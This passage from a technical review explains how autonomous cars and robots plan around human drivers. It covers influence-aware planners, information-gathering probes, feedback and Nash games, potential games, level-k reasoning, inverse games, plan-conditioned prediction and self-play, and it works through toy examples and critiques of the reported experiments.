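For step 3, Sadigh uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from successive gradients and so needs fewer iterations. The planner ran in close to real time with one human driver. Sadigh considers the problem harder with several drivers who also react to one another, both because of the computation and because it isn't obvious how to set up the model.

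The derivative also applies only when the driver's reward is smooth and the best response isn't at a limit such as full braking. It describes small adjustments, so it can't predict when a tiny change in the car's plan will make a driver switch between braking and accelerating past the car. Similarly, an optimiser that starts from a plan to merge behind may never find the plan to merge ahead. Dragan acknowledges that escaping poor local solutions in real time becomes harder as the models of people become more complex.

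The planner also assumes that the driver will certainly choose the best action, even though it learned the weights by assuming that people only tend to choose better ones. Sadigh lists planning with a probability distribution over the driver's responses as a next step.

### What the car did and how drivers reacted

Sadigh tested the planner with ten people who had each held a licence for at least two years. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, it also included a term for affecting the human driver in some way.

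| Added reward | What the car did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives slowly | Merged in front of them | Drove significantly slower |
| Human moves left, or right | Straddled two lanes | Moved significantly further to the intended side |
| Human crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often |

In each case the designers specified the effect, and the optimiser found the manoeuvre. Nobody had programmed the car to reverse at a junction as a signal that the other driver could go first. Backing up made it safer for the modelled driver to go, so the model predicted that the driver would. According to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, the car also merged in front of people when this merely helped it reach its own goal faster.

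All the effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the analysis drew on many measurements from the same ten people. Participants moved in the intended direction but didn't match a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. A rough model could have predicted the direction, at least for the merge, because almost anyone brakes when a car pulls in close ahead. How much the driver brakes matters more to a planner that relies on the resulting gap, and the model predicted this imperfectly.

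The car had a different goal in each condition, so the results show that a car can get people to respond as its designers intend, but not how much modelling that response improves an ordinary merge. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, addresses that question more directly. It reports that a car planning with the response model is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

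### Probing a driver's style

A single set of weights can't describe everyone. Some drivers never let anyone in, and others are looking at their phones. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues let the car estimate the other driver's type during the encounter and choose its movements partly to improve that estimate.

The car starts with a probability b(θ) for each type of driver θ, and updates it after seeing what the driver does:

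new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(u_H | u_R, θ).

The experiments used two types, attentive and distracted. The researchers made the distracted type by reducing the learned reward function's weight on avoiding collisions.

In the toy example, suppose that a distracted driver puts a weight of 1/3 instead of 3 on responding to the intrusion. The same calculation then gives a response of 0.5 instead of 1.5. If the car stays in the middle of its lane, neither type of driver slows down, so the car gets no information about which type it faces. If it moves over by half a metre, the predicted slowdown is 0.75 metres per second for an attentive driver and 0.25 for a distracted one. Suppose real drivers vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the car starts with even odds on the two types. If the driver slows by 0.75, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 88%. If the car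 moves over by only a third of a metre and the driver slows by the amount predicted for an attentive driver, the probability rises to 71%.

A third of a metre is also what this car would choose if it cared only about its original reward and gave both types even odds. To make it go further, the designer has to reward it for learning. Sadigh and colleagues measure the car's uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs,

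H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ),

which is highest when all the types are equally likely and zero when the car is certain. They add the expected fall in entropy to the car's ordinary reward and set the balance between the two by experiment. In principle, a planner could work out the exact value of information for everything the car might do later, but that problem is intractable with continuous states and actions.

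The resulting car nudged towards the next lane, braked lightly in front of the driver behind it, or inched into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in a simulator study of these three situations, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. The car's estimates of whether drivers were attentive were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched. Averaged over the probing and watching versions, it assigned a 0.66 probability of being attentive to drivers who were, and 0.34 to distracted ones. This often left considerable doubt, even though the study covered only two types of driver, which the researchers had defined in advance. Telling apart a cautious driver, an aggressive one and someone who has misread the situation would presumably be harder.

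The same method can estimate what a driver intends. In a simulation Sadigh describes, a self-driving car slowed down and shifted away from a driver beside it to find out whether that driver wanted to merge. The driver wanted to, and finished merging sooner than when the car only watched, although the car had no reward for helping.

Probing a driver's attention by braking in front of them is most dangerous when they aren't paying attention. The planner partly allowed for this. With distracted participants, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or stopped and backed out of the junction. But Sadigh also found that the ordinary reward for safety and progress was insufficient, and sometimes led the car dangerously close to the human's vehicle or even into a collision. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people accept being probed, and they note that a defensive driver might become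 more aggressive in response. The model can't represent that change because it holds the driver's style constant.

### What a driver can foresee

Both planners assume that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Sadigh starts from a more realistic description, in which the driver predicts the car's next few moments from its movements so far and responds to that prediction. The planner then replaces the prediction with the car's actual plan. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that the horizon is short enough for a driver to predict the car's course well, and that the car plans again after every step. Sadigh writes that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios" but is useful enough for everyday driving.

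That assumption is reasonable when the car is already drifting steadily across the line, but less so when it is driving straight and plans to swerve a moment later. The modelled driver may start braking before the swerve begins, so the car relies on room that a real driver has no reason to make yet. Replanning helps, because the car will soon detect that the driver hasn't braked, and can respond if it still has space to change course. But each new plan repeats the assumption. Sadigh also says that driving on real roads would need a longer planning horizon, and the further ahead the car plans, the less of its plan a driver can foresee.

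One remedy is to make the car easier to predict. Dragan describes robots that choose plans whose first few actions make the rest predictable, even if another plan would be slightly more efficient. In user studies, people seemed to find such robots easier to coordinate with. A car could similarly begin a merge early and gradually, so the driver has time to recognise it.

A driver who knows exactly what the car intends may still not treat its plan as fixed, and may accelerate because they expect the car to yield, as the robot in the merge game would. The planner can't represent a driver who reasons this way, because it assumes that the driver takes the plan as given. Researchers who model influence in both directions have blamed this assumption for a collision in simulation. The planner of Fisac and colleagues relaxes the assumption by letting the car lead only one step at a time.

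## Planning for people who respond and influence back

Fisac and colleagues describe a driver who is about to pass a truck in the next lane when another car comes up fast behind the truck, trying to cut in ahead of the driver. The driver can brake and let the other car through, or accelerate, which may close the gap soon enough for the other car to give up. Each driver responds to the other while trying to influence them, so neither can treat the other's plan as fixed.

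When a robot plans around a forecast of what a person will do, only the robot responds, and when it commits to a plan first, only the person does. A third approach lets both respond as the situation develops. Fisac and colleagues keep the car as leader, but it leads only one step at a time. Other researchers use a model with no leader and look for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier to extend to more than two parties.

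### Leading one step at a time

Suppose the merge takes two steps. In the first, the car draws level with the gap, and the human opens it (yields) or keeps it closed (holds). In the second, the car merges or falls back. The payoffs are the same as in the original table.

If the car leads with an open-loop plan, it commits at the start to merging in the second step, whatever happens. As in the original game, the human then yields and the car gets 3.

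With a feedback strategy, the car decides in the second step, after seeing the gap. If the gap is closed, the car falls back, because 1 is better than −20. A human who works this out in advance will hold and get 3 instead of 1. The car moves first in both versions, but with a feedback strategy it gets only 1 instead of 3, because it can no longer commit to a merge that it would abandon on finding the gap closed.

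A car that leads step by step can still influence the driver, without relying on a threat to crash, by changing the situation so that yielding is the driver's better option. Suppose the car can speed up in the first step until it is slightly ahead, which lowers its payoff by 0.5. The driver can now close the gap only by accelerating hard, which lowers the driver's payoff by 4. Holding gives the driver 3 − 4 = −1 and yielding still gives 1, so the driver yields and the car gets 2.5.

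Open-loop and feedback solutions also differ when nobody leads. A feedback equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that its rules remain an equilibrium from any point the game might reach (*First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, 2020). The two kinds of solution give the same path for one driver planning alone, unless something unexpected happens, but they generally differ even without surprises when there are several players whose interests aren't directly opposed, according to *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024).

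Feedback solutions take more computation than open-loop ones. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes an open-loop equilibrium among N parties as N linked optimisation problems. A feedback equilibrium requires solving a separate equilibrium problem at every time step, each nested inside the one before.

### A five-second game that guides a half-second plan

Fisac and colleagues make the feedback game manageable by simplifying the vehicles' motion. Their game has ten steps of half a second, and it lets a car reach any permitted sideways speed within one step. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For every state on the grid, it does the following:

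1. For each action the car might take, it works out what every possible response is worth to the human. This is the immediate reward plus the value, already computed, of the state that follows.
2. It turns these values into probabilities with the noisy-rationality formula.
3. It averages the car's own reward and later value over the human's responses.
4. It stores the car's best action and what the state is worth to each side.

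In symbols, with s for the simplified state, s′ for the next one, and a_R and a_H for the two sides' actions,

Q_R(s, a_R) = Σ P(a_H | s, a_R) × [r_R(s, a_R, a_H) + V_R(s′)]

V_R(s) = max over a_R of Q_R(s, a_R).

The sum runs over the human's possible actions. The human sees the car's current action before responding, but the car's later actions aren't fixed yet. V_R(s′) accounts for both sides choosing again at each later state.

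A second planner chooses the actions the car carries out, rather than taking them from this coarse game. It plans half a second ahead with a realistic model of the vehicles, and maximises the reward over that time plus V_R for the state at the end. Including V_R matters for a manoeuvre such as overtaking, where the car has to pull out well before it gains anything. Without it, the planner would account for the drawbacks of pulling out but not the later benefit.

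Fisac and colleagues computed the values in advance and stored them in a table so the car could look them up while driving. A different road layout would need its own table. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so they limited the game to the car and one human driver.

### Merging and overtaking in simulation

The tests used a simulated two-lane highway. One version of the game assumed the human would stay in the left lane. The other let the human change lanes, which required a grid of 226,800 points instead of about 74,000. The table compares both with the half-second planner on its own.

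| Scenario | Half-second planner alone | With game, human stays in lane | With game, human can change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge (car starts ahead) | Merges slowly | Merges quickly | Merges quickly |
| Hard merge (car starts behind, in the other lane) | Passes but doesn't merge | Passes and merges | Passes and merges |
| Overtaking (car starts behind, in the same lane) | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Changes lane, passes and returns | Closes in so that the human moves over; changes lane if that fails |

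Fisac and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the car ended up in front of the human. They had also given the car a preference for being ahead and a target speed slightly above the human's. The results therefore show that the game helped the car get past, though a good driver shouldn't always do that. In one overtaking run the car reached 39.94 metres per second (144 km/h), nearly 5 metres per second above its target. Fisac and colleagues call closing in from behind "tailgating". They stress that how aggressively the car drives depends on the objective its designers give it.

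To test whether the game helped simply by making the car look further ahead, Fisac and colleagues built a stronger planner without the game. It looked two seconds ahead and started its search from several different manoeuvres, which made it too slow for real-time use. The planner assumed that the human knew its plan. In the overtaking scenario, the car still stayed behind even when the simulated human did know the plan. When the human instead kept to a steady 24 metres per second, the car had to brake abruptly because at every step it had expected the human to accelerate as hard as possible to get out of its way.

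Fisac and colleagues conclude that the planner's main problem was its assumption about what the human knows. The braking supports this, since the car kept counting on a response to a plan that the human wasn't following. But the comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the planner didn't look far enough ahead. It looked only two seconds ahead because going further took too much computation, while the planner with the game could look more than five seconds ahead.

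Fisac and colleagues also tested a car that assumes it can influence the human's whole half-second plan. They had left out the gradient term that Sadigh's planner uses for this. When they restored it in the hard merge, both versions of the car tried to move across before passing the human, and collided. In some other situations the term made no difference.

Their explanation is that the car relied on the human to make room in advance. This fits the collision, although the simulated human correctly predicted the car's motion for the next half-second, the full length of the detailed plan. The car may also have been wrong about what the human wanted. Either way, the car's error in predicting the human's response was enough to cause a crash.

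Fisac and colleagues simulated the human in all these tests, so the results show what happens when the car's model of a driver differs from the model used to simulate one, but not how often real drivers would make room. The car's behavior also depended on β, the planner's confidence in its driver model. The car overtook when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3.

In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues tested their planner with a person, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated car past four closely spaced automated trucks. The nearest truck behind the car used the game to plan its response. In one scenario, a countdown warned the person of a car approaching head-on. The truck that used the long-range game braked early and opened a wide gap. A truck with only the half-second planner did not brake until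 the person was already moving in, and in a more difficult run it almost hit the person's car.

In another scenario, the countdown was for an exit ramp and the person didn't need to cut in. The truck using the game-theoretic planner closed the gap slightly to discourage the person from cutting in. Stefansson and colleagues had to add a heavy penalty for a collision between the person and the oncoming car, because otherwise the truck might have blocked the person from escaping.

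The researchers recorded a person driving with the truck that used the game-theoretic planner, then replayed that driving for the other truck. Swapping the trucks gave similar results. The comparison shows that the game-theoretic planner helped the truck prepare for a merge, but it provides little evidence about how the truck and the person influence each other, because the replayed driver couldn't react differently to the second truck.

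### Finding an equilibrium without a leader

A grid over every possible state soon becomes too large as vehicles are added. Most faster methods start from a guess at everyone's plans and improve it until no one can gain much by changing their own plan.

Suppose a robot and a person are walking towards each other in a corridor. The robot steps aside by a metres, and the person steps b metres the other way. Both would like to pass 1 metre apart, but neither likes stepping aside, and the person dislikes it twice as much:

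C_R = (1 − a − b)² + a²

C_H = (1 − a − b)² + 2b²

The robot and the person each choose actions to minimize their own cost. The robot's best response is a = (1 − b)/2, and the person's is b = (1 − a)/3. Both equations hold only at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

If the robot led instead and counted on the person to respond, it would step aside by only 0.31 metres and leave the person to move 0.23. The robot's cost would fall from 0.32 to 0.31, while the person's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. A robot that plans for the Nash equilibrium doesn't try to gain from the person's response in this way.

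In **iterated best response**, the parties take turns revising their plans. If the person initially plans not to move, the robot responds with 0.5, the person with 0.17, the robot with 0.42, and so on, approaching 0.4 for the robot and 0.2 for the person. In the merge game, the outcome depends on the order of revisions. If both initially plan to go, whoever revises first yields and the other goes. If they always revise at the same time, they alternate forever between both yielding and both going.

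*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to highway traffic in which vehicles choose lanes as well as speeds. On its turn, each vehicle maps the free gaps in every lane at every time step, given the others' current plans, and looks for the best route through them. Käfer and colleagues note that the starting plans and the order in which vehicles revise them can affect which equilibrium the method reaches.

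The **iterative linear-quadratic games** method uses a class of games that computers can solve quickly. If the robot and the person in the corridor are already d metres apart sideways, the same calculation gives a = 0.4(1 − d) and b = 0.2(1 − d). These are feedback strategies, since they specify what to do for any d. They result in costs of 0.32(1 − d)² for the robot and 0.24(1 − d)² for the person. The algorithm can treat these as the cost of reaching the last step at distance d, solve the step before in the same way, and continue back to the start. This backward calculation uses coupled Riccati equations, which are "coupled" because each party's rule depends on the others' rules.

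The calculation works when motion is linear and costs are quadratic, which isn't the case for real driving. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, therefore solve a series of approximations:

1. Simulate everyone's movements under the current strategies.
2. Near those movements, replace the true motion with a linear model and the true costs with quadratic ones.
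3. Solve the approximate game with the coupled Riccati equations to get new strategies.
4. Move a small part of the way towards the new strategies and repeat until the movements stop changing.

The steps have to be small because the approximation holds only near the current movements. With one driver, the algorithm could check after each step that the driver's cost had fallen. In a game, one party's cost may fall while another's rises, so the algorithm has no such check and may not converge. If it converges, the result is an equilibrium of the approximate game, but not necessarily of the original one.

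Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tried 500 random starting guesses for the solution to a game in which three people swap places in a narrow hallway. They replaced six attempts that failed to settle. Five others ended in odd solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other. The rest fell into three groups that differed in who made room for whom. The people had the same goals and objective functions every time, so the starting guess alone determined the outcome.

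Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also ran the method on a small robot crossing a room with two people. The robot planned ten seconds ahead and replanned every quarter of a second. When one person made an unexpected sharp turn, the robot moved further to the right and then turned left to keep its distance. They note that such a robot may be less cautious than one without a game model, because it assumes that people also want to avoid a collision.

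### Shared limits on distance

The corridor game penalises closeness but does not forbid it, and the two sides end up 0.6 metres apart instead of 1. Many planners instead set a minimum distance as a constraint that no plan may break. Each party's permitted plans then depend on what the others choose, and the solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium.

A shared constraint can create many more equilibria. Suppose the robot and the person must pass at least 1 metre apart, and each wants only to keep its own sidestep small. Any split of that metre is an equilibrium, even if the person moves 90 centimetres and the robot 10. Neither can move less without breaking the limit, and neither gains by moving more. The constraint keeps the joint plan safe but doesn't determine how much each should move.

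*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that searches for such an equilibrium by adding up how much each driver could gain by switching plans alone. In the merge game, this sum is 42 if both go, 6 if both hang back and zero at either pure equilibrium. The algorithm looks for a pair of plans with a sum of zero, but it compares each pair with only a random sample of alternatives, so a driver might still have a better plan that the sample missed.

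Naidja and colleagues tested the method on a track with an automated Renault Zoé and a car driven by a person. The two cars approached a junction from opposite directions and both turned left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed behind the other car without stopping. In another, it crossed first while the other car was still some way off. These runs show that the method works on a full-size car. But neither run involved much conflict over who would go first, and the researchers didn't compare the Zoé with a simpler planner, which might well have driven the same way.

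Newton's method, a common alternative to random search, looks for plans at which no small change has a first-order effect on anyone's objective. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, point out that such plans needn't be equilibria. For example, a car heading for the exact middle of an obstacle may gain nothing at first order by veering slightly left or right, although a swerve either way would be better. Their solver tests for this and directs the search away from many of these false solutions.

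In simulated merges with two to eight vehicles, a single search still often returned a plan that failed the test. With up to ten random starts, the solver found a plan that passed in every game with up to seven vehicles and in 98% of games with eight. Zhang and Tsiotras also used the solver to race four miniature cars close together without collisions. It planned for all four cars, so there were no drivers who could choose to depart from the equilibrium, as there are in traffic.

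### Potential games

In some games, a single optimisation can find an equilibrium for everyone. For the original corridor game, define

Φ = (1 − a − b)² + a² + 2b².

When the robot changes a, Φ changes by exactly as much as the robot's cost, and the same holds for the person's cost when the person changes b. At the minimum of Φ, then, neither can lower its own cost by changing alone. Φ is called a potential function, and a game that has one is a potential game. Minimising Φ gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 in one calculation, without updating a and b in turn.

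The potential differs from the total cost, C_R + C_H, which counts the shared term (1 − a − b)² twice and is lowest at a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. Both sides would have lower costs there than at the potential's minimum, but each could then reduce its own cost further by stepping aside less.

*Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives a condition under which driving is a potential game. Each vehicle's cost must consist of a part that depends only on its own plan and, for each other vehicle, a part that is the same in both vehicles' costs. Both must therefore give the same weight to how close they are, which is doubtful when one is a pedestrian and the other is a truck.

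Käfer and colleagues avoid this by giving each vehicle a cost that depends only on its own plan and using shared constraints to prevent collisions. The potential is then the total cost. In the corridor with a 1-metre limit, minimising it means the robot moves 67 centimetres and the person 33. This is a reasonable way for an engineer to choose a split, but the person in the corridor has no particular reason to choose the same one. In the merge game, both pure equilibria have the same potential, so minimising it doesn't select between them.

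*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simple version for two vehicles. Each vehicle has a short list of possible accelerations, and the controller computes the potential for every pair of accelerations and picks the pair with the lowest. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as vehicles or actions are added.

Liu and Liu save time by spreading the work over successive replanning steps. Their planner starts from its previous solution, shifted forward by one step, and makes only two or three improvements before the car acts. In a simulation of five vehicles crossing a junction, this worked well while the vehicles were far apart. The errors were largest near the middle of the junction, where mistakes are most dangerous, because the best plans changed quickly there from one step to the next.

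An optimiser can get stuck in a poor local equilibrium, such as passing someone on the left when the right would be better. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first lists the combinations of sides on which everyone could pass, then keeps the most promising few and solves a potential game for each. In 100 simulations with three robots, the average completion time was 16.1 seconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for an ordinary potential game. The robots also kept further apart, although their paths were slightly longer.

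### How many people the game can include

Solve times range from hundredths of a second to minutes. The slower methods include *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), which is meant to simulate traffic, not control a car. The computers, planning horizons and vehicle models all differ, so the times in the table aren't directly comparable.

| Work | Parties | Time per solution | Setting |
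|---|---|---|---|
| Naidja and colleagues | 2 | 20 to 49 ms | Planner for a full-size car |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | 3 | Under 50 ms | Small robot and two people |
| Zhang and Tsiotras | 4 | Usually under 130 ms | Miniature race cars |
| Imran and colleagues | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 22, 44, 168, 1,144 ms | Simulated robots |
| *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* | 2, 3, 4 | 1.9, 5.2, 10.4 s | Simulated drivers |
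| Käfer and colleagues | 6 | 297 s | Simulated highway merge |

Several methods can replan fast enough for driving when two to five parties are involved. With six parties, the method of Imran and colleagues takes about 1.15 seconds on average, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 23 metres. The method spends most of that time listing and ranking the possible ways to pass.

Other methods also need more computation with each added party. In the simulations of Zhang and Tsiotras, the number of collision constraints rises from 80 with two vehicles to 2,240 with eight, because each pair needs its own constraints. For the linear-quadratic method, the computation needed to solve the Riccati equations grows with the cube of the number of parties times the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of parties usually doubles the number of state variables too, so this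 computation could increase 64-fold. A car in dense traffic would therefore have to choose a few neighbours to include in the game.

Except for the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, the planners in the table that can run in real time get much of their speed by looking for open-loop equilibria, which are easier to compute. In an open-loop equilibrium, each party's plan is the best response to the others' plans, but no party expects its current actions to change what the others do later. A car using such a planner could adjust to a driver who makes room, but it wouldn't speed up to make yielding the driver's better option. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that open-loop and feedback equilibria often differ greatly in general-sum games.

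The fast methods also mostly find local equilibria, where no party can gain by slightly changing its own plan but one might still gain from a completely different manoeuvre. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) searches for global equilibria, where no party can gain from any change to its own plan, but it computes one plan for the whole horizon because replanning at every step would take too long.

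Even a global equilibrium predicts a person's behaviour only if the person is playing the same game and expects the same equilibrium. Imran and colleagues tested a case where these conditions fail by having a pedestrian walk unpredictably between two robots. The solver crashed when it used the ordinary potential game. When the robots had several ways to pass available, they switched to another equilibrium and went around the pedestrian.

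## Modelling people as limited reasoners or learning their responses

An equilibrium planner assumes that the driver beside the ramp has found a plan that fits everyone else's, but real drivers often do something simpler. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, point out that drivers sometimes just react to what they see, as when following another car. At other times they predict what others will do and weigh yielding against passing, but even this doesn't require solving a game. On this view, a robot should plan with a model of how people actually reason or react, either taken from theories of limited reasoning or learned from recorded or simulated traffic.

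### A few steps of reasoning

Level-k models start from a level-0 driver, who ignores what others might decide. In *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), this driver treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles. In the merge game, a level-0 human holds because a car standing on the ramp gives no reason to brake. A level-1 human assumes that the robot is level 0 and will merge, so the best response is to yield. A level-2 human assumes that the robot is level 1 and will wait, so the best response is to hold. A level-3 human yields again, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels.

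This is iterated best response, stopped after k steps. In the merge game, the prediction therefore depends on where the reasoning stops, whereas in the corridor game, higher levels get steadily closer to the equilibrium.

Level-k drivers can be wrong about each other. If a level-2 human meets a level-1 robot, the human goes first and the robot waits, as both expected. But two level-1 drivers hang back, and two level-2 drivers collide. A pure equilibrium rules out such mistakes by definition, although people in real traffic hesitate and crash.

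*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) cites experiments in which people reasoned to level 3 at most, though it notes that this limit may depend on the game. Researchers often use only two levels. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* uses levels 0 and 1, because a level-2 driver behaves much like a level-0 one. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (2018) uses level 1 as a conservative type and level 2 as an aggressive one. With only two types, the level is little more than a label for how assertive the driver is.

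The predictions also depend heavily on the behaviour assumed at level 0. If the level-0 human always made room for others, every prediction in the merge game would reverse, so a level-1 robot would merge and a level-2 human would yield.

Cognitive-hierarchy models relax the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level lower. In *CHARMS* (2025), a level-k driver expects a mixture of all the lower levels, but still nobody who reasons as deeply as they do. Suppose a level-2 human thinks that a share p of other drivers are level 0 and the rest are level 1. The expected payoff is 3(1 − p) − 20p for holding and p for yielding, so holding is better only if p is below 1/8. This human would therefore yield if they thought one driver in five was level 0, although an ordinary level-2 human always holds.

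### Estimating a driver's level

A robot can't see a driver's level, but it can estimate it by Bayes' rule, as Sadigh's car did to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on level 0, who will hold, and level 1, who will yield. Because the model allows for noisy choices, a level-1 driver eases off with probability 0.8 in each half-second, and a level-0 driver with probability 0.2. If the driver eases off once, the probability of level 1 rises to 80%. The robot should merge only if the chance that the driver will hold is below 1/8, and that chance is still 20%, so it waits. If the driver eases off again, the chance drops to 6% and the robot begins to merge. If the driver then stops easing off before the robot has crossed the line, the chance returns to 20%, and the robot should stay in its lane.

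The calculation treats each half-second as independent evidence. A driver slowing for a bend will ease off for several half-seconds in a row for a reason unrelated to the robot, and the robot will become confident too quickly. Drivers may also change their level during an encounter, which makes the earlier evidence misleading. *Act to Reason* (2021) models drivers who choose their level from moment to moment. In its simulations, these drivers collided much less often than drivers with fixed levels. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) replaces the few separate levels with a continuous scale.

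### Working out what people want

Two drivers who reason equally deeply may still have different objectives, such as a preferred speed or lane. Inverse game methods assume that the parties were playing a game and estimate their objectives from their observed movements.

The corridor game shows why the other party matters. The robot stepped aside by 0.4 metres and the person by 0.2, leaving them 0.4 metres short of the 1 metre that both wanted. Let w be how much the person dislikes stepping aside, relative to how much they dislike being too close. The person's move was a best response if

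w = (1 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2,

which is the true value. If an observer fits the person alone and leaves out the robot's step, the calculation becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.2, and w comes out as 4. The person seems twice as reluctant to move as they really are. Both values of w explain the recording, but they disagree about what happens if the robot walks straight ahead next time. With w = 4, the person should step aside by 20 centimetres, when they would really move 33.

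An observer who knows the robot's whole path could include it in the person's cost function, as Sadigh did when learning a driver's reward. This works in an open-loop Nash equilibrium because each side takes the other's plan as fixed. It works less well when people try to influence each other. If a driver accelerates to make another car give up on a gap, and the observer treats the other car's retreat as fixed, the driver will seem to like accelerating for its own sake. The method also needs a complete recording, whereas a robot in traffic has to estimate objectives before anyone has finished moving.

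Liu (2023), in *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives*, describes a planner that estimates objectives and plans at the same time. It repeats these steps:

1. Guess every other driver's preferred speed and lane.
2. Solve for a generalised Nash equilibrium under that guess.
3. Compare the solution with the movements observed so far.
4. Use the derivative of the solution with respect to the guess to find preferences that make those movements more probable.

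The robot then uses the equilibrium both to predict what the others will do and to plan its own actions. Liu tested the planner on simulated ramp merges with three, five and seven vehicles, running each 100 times. It performed almost as well as a planner that knew the true objectives. This is a good result for the estimation method, but the simulated drivers had the kind of preferences the planner was designed to estimate, and real drivers may have others.

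Even a model that fits a person's behaviour perfectly may leave the size of their crash penalty unknown. When a human yields to a merging robot, the robot can infer that the human prefers yielding to crashing, but not whether the crash penalty is 20 or 200, because the human would yield either way. Liu also trained a neural network to return a range of possible objectives instead of a single estimate. On movements unlike its training data, the network could give wrong answers with high confidence.

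### Forecasts that depend on the robot's plan

Instead of estimating objectives, a neural network can learn people's responses directly from recordings. An ordinary predictor estimates P(u_H | history), the probability of each path the human might take given everyone's movements so far. A plan-conditioned predictor estimates

P(u_H | history, u_R),

where u_R is a plan that the robot is considering. The planner tries several plans, gets a separate forecast for each and picks the plan with the best expected result. This does the same job as Sadigh's response function without assuming that the human maximises anything.

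GameFormer, a network that Huang, Liu and Lv presented in 2023, combines learning with level-k reasoning. Its first decoding layer predicts a set of paths for each vehicle. Each later layer revises each vehicle's paths using the previous layer's predictions for the others. Each layer corresponds to a level of reasoning, and the network learns from recorded traffic how a vehicle at each level responds.

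*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh et al., 2026) reports how such planners score on InterPlan, a simulated test of unusual situations such as construction zones, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. GameFormer scores 11 out of 100. DTPP, which uses plan-conditioned forecasts, scores 25, and PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 42. GameFormer learned by imitating recorded driving, and other planners trained that way score between 4 and 37, so its low score is probably due more to unfamiliar scenes than to its use of levels of reasoning.

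A deeper problem is that two drivers' movements can be correlated in the recordings without one causing the other. Suppose a dataset contains 100 encounters at a ramp. In half of them, the driver on the main road has already decided to let the other car in and waves. The car on the ramp merges in 45 of these. In 5 of the other 50, it starts to merge, finds no room and pulls back. Of the 50 cars that started to merge, 45 got room, so a predictor trained on this data forecasts a 90% chance that the driver will make room if the robot merges.

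But the drivers had decided to make room before the other cars merged, so the merging didn't cause their decision. The merging drivers went because they saw the wave. If a robot can't see waves and merges at every opportunity, drivers will make room for it only half the time. In the merge game, the robot would expect an average payoff of 0.7 from merging but get −8.5.

Better inputs help with this. If the history shows that the driver has already begun to slow down, the predictor needn't attribute the slowing to the robot's plan. But a dataset that contains only positions and speeds won't show a wave or eye contact. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys had neglected. This is whether a model still holds when a vehicle does something it didn't do in the recording. A more direct remedy is to let the robot vary its own behaviour and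 record what happens. Researchers can do that in a simulator, but not on public roads with the risky merges that matter most.

### Policies trained by self-play

In self-play, one neural network drives every vehicle in a simulation. Each vehicle earns a reward for its own driving, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. As the network improves, the traffic around each vehicle improves too. The network learns how a vehicle's actions cause others to respond, because the other vehicles react to what it does, but those vehicles are driven by copies of the same network.

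Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple on a far larger scale than anyone before. In their simulator, Gigaflow, the network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users. The reward favoured reaching a destination and staying in lane, and penalised faults such as collisions and running red lights. Each vehicle had its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. No vehicle could see another's weights or destination. In a later test, the trained network turned left when an oncoming vehicle yielded and waited when it didn't.

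Self-play moves most of the computation into training. An equilibrium solver searches for a solution every time it replans, while a trained network only calculates the next action. However, self-play does not guarantee that the network's behaviour is an equilibrium.

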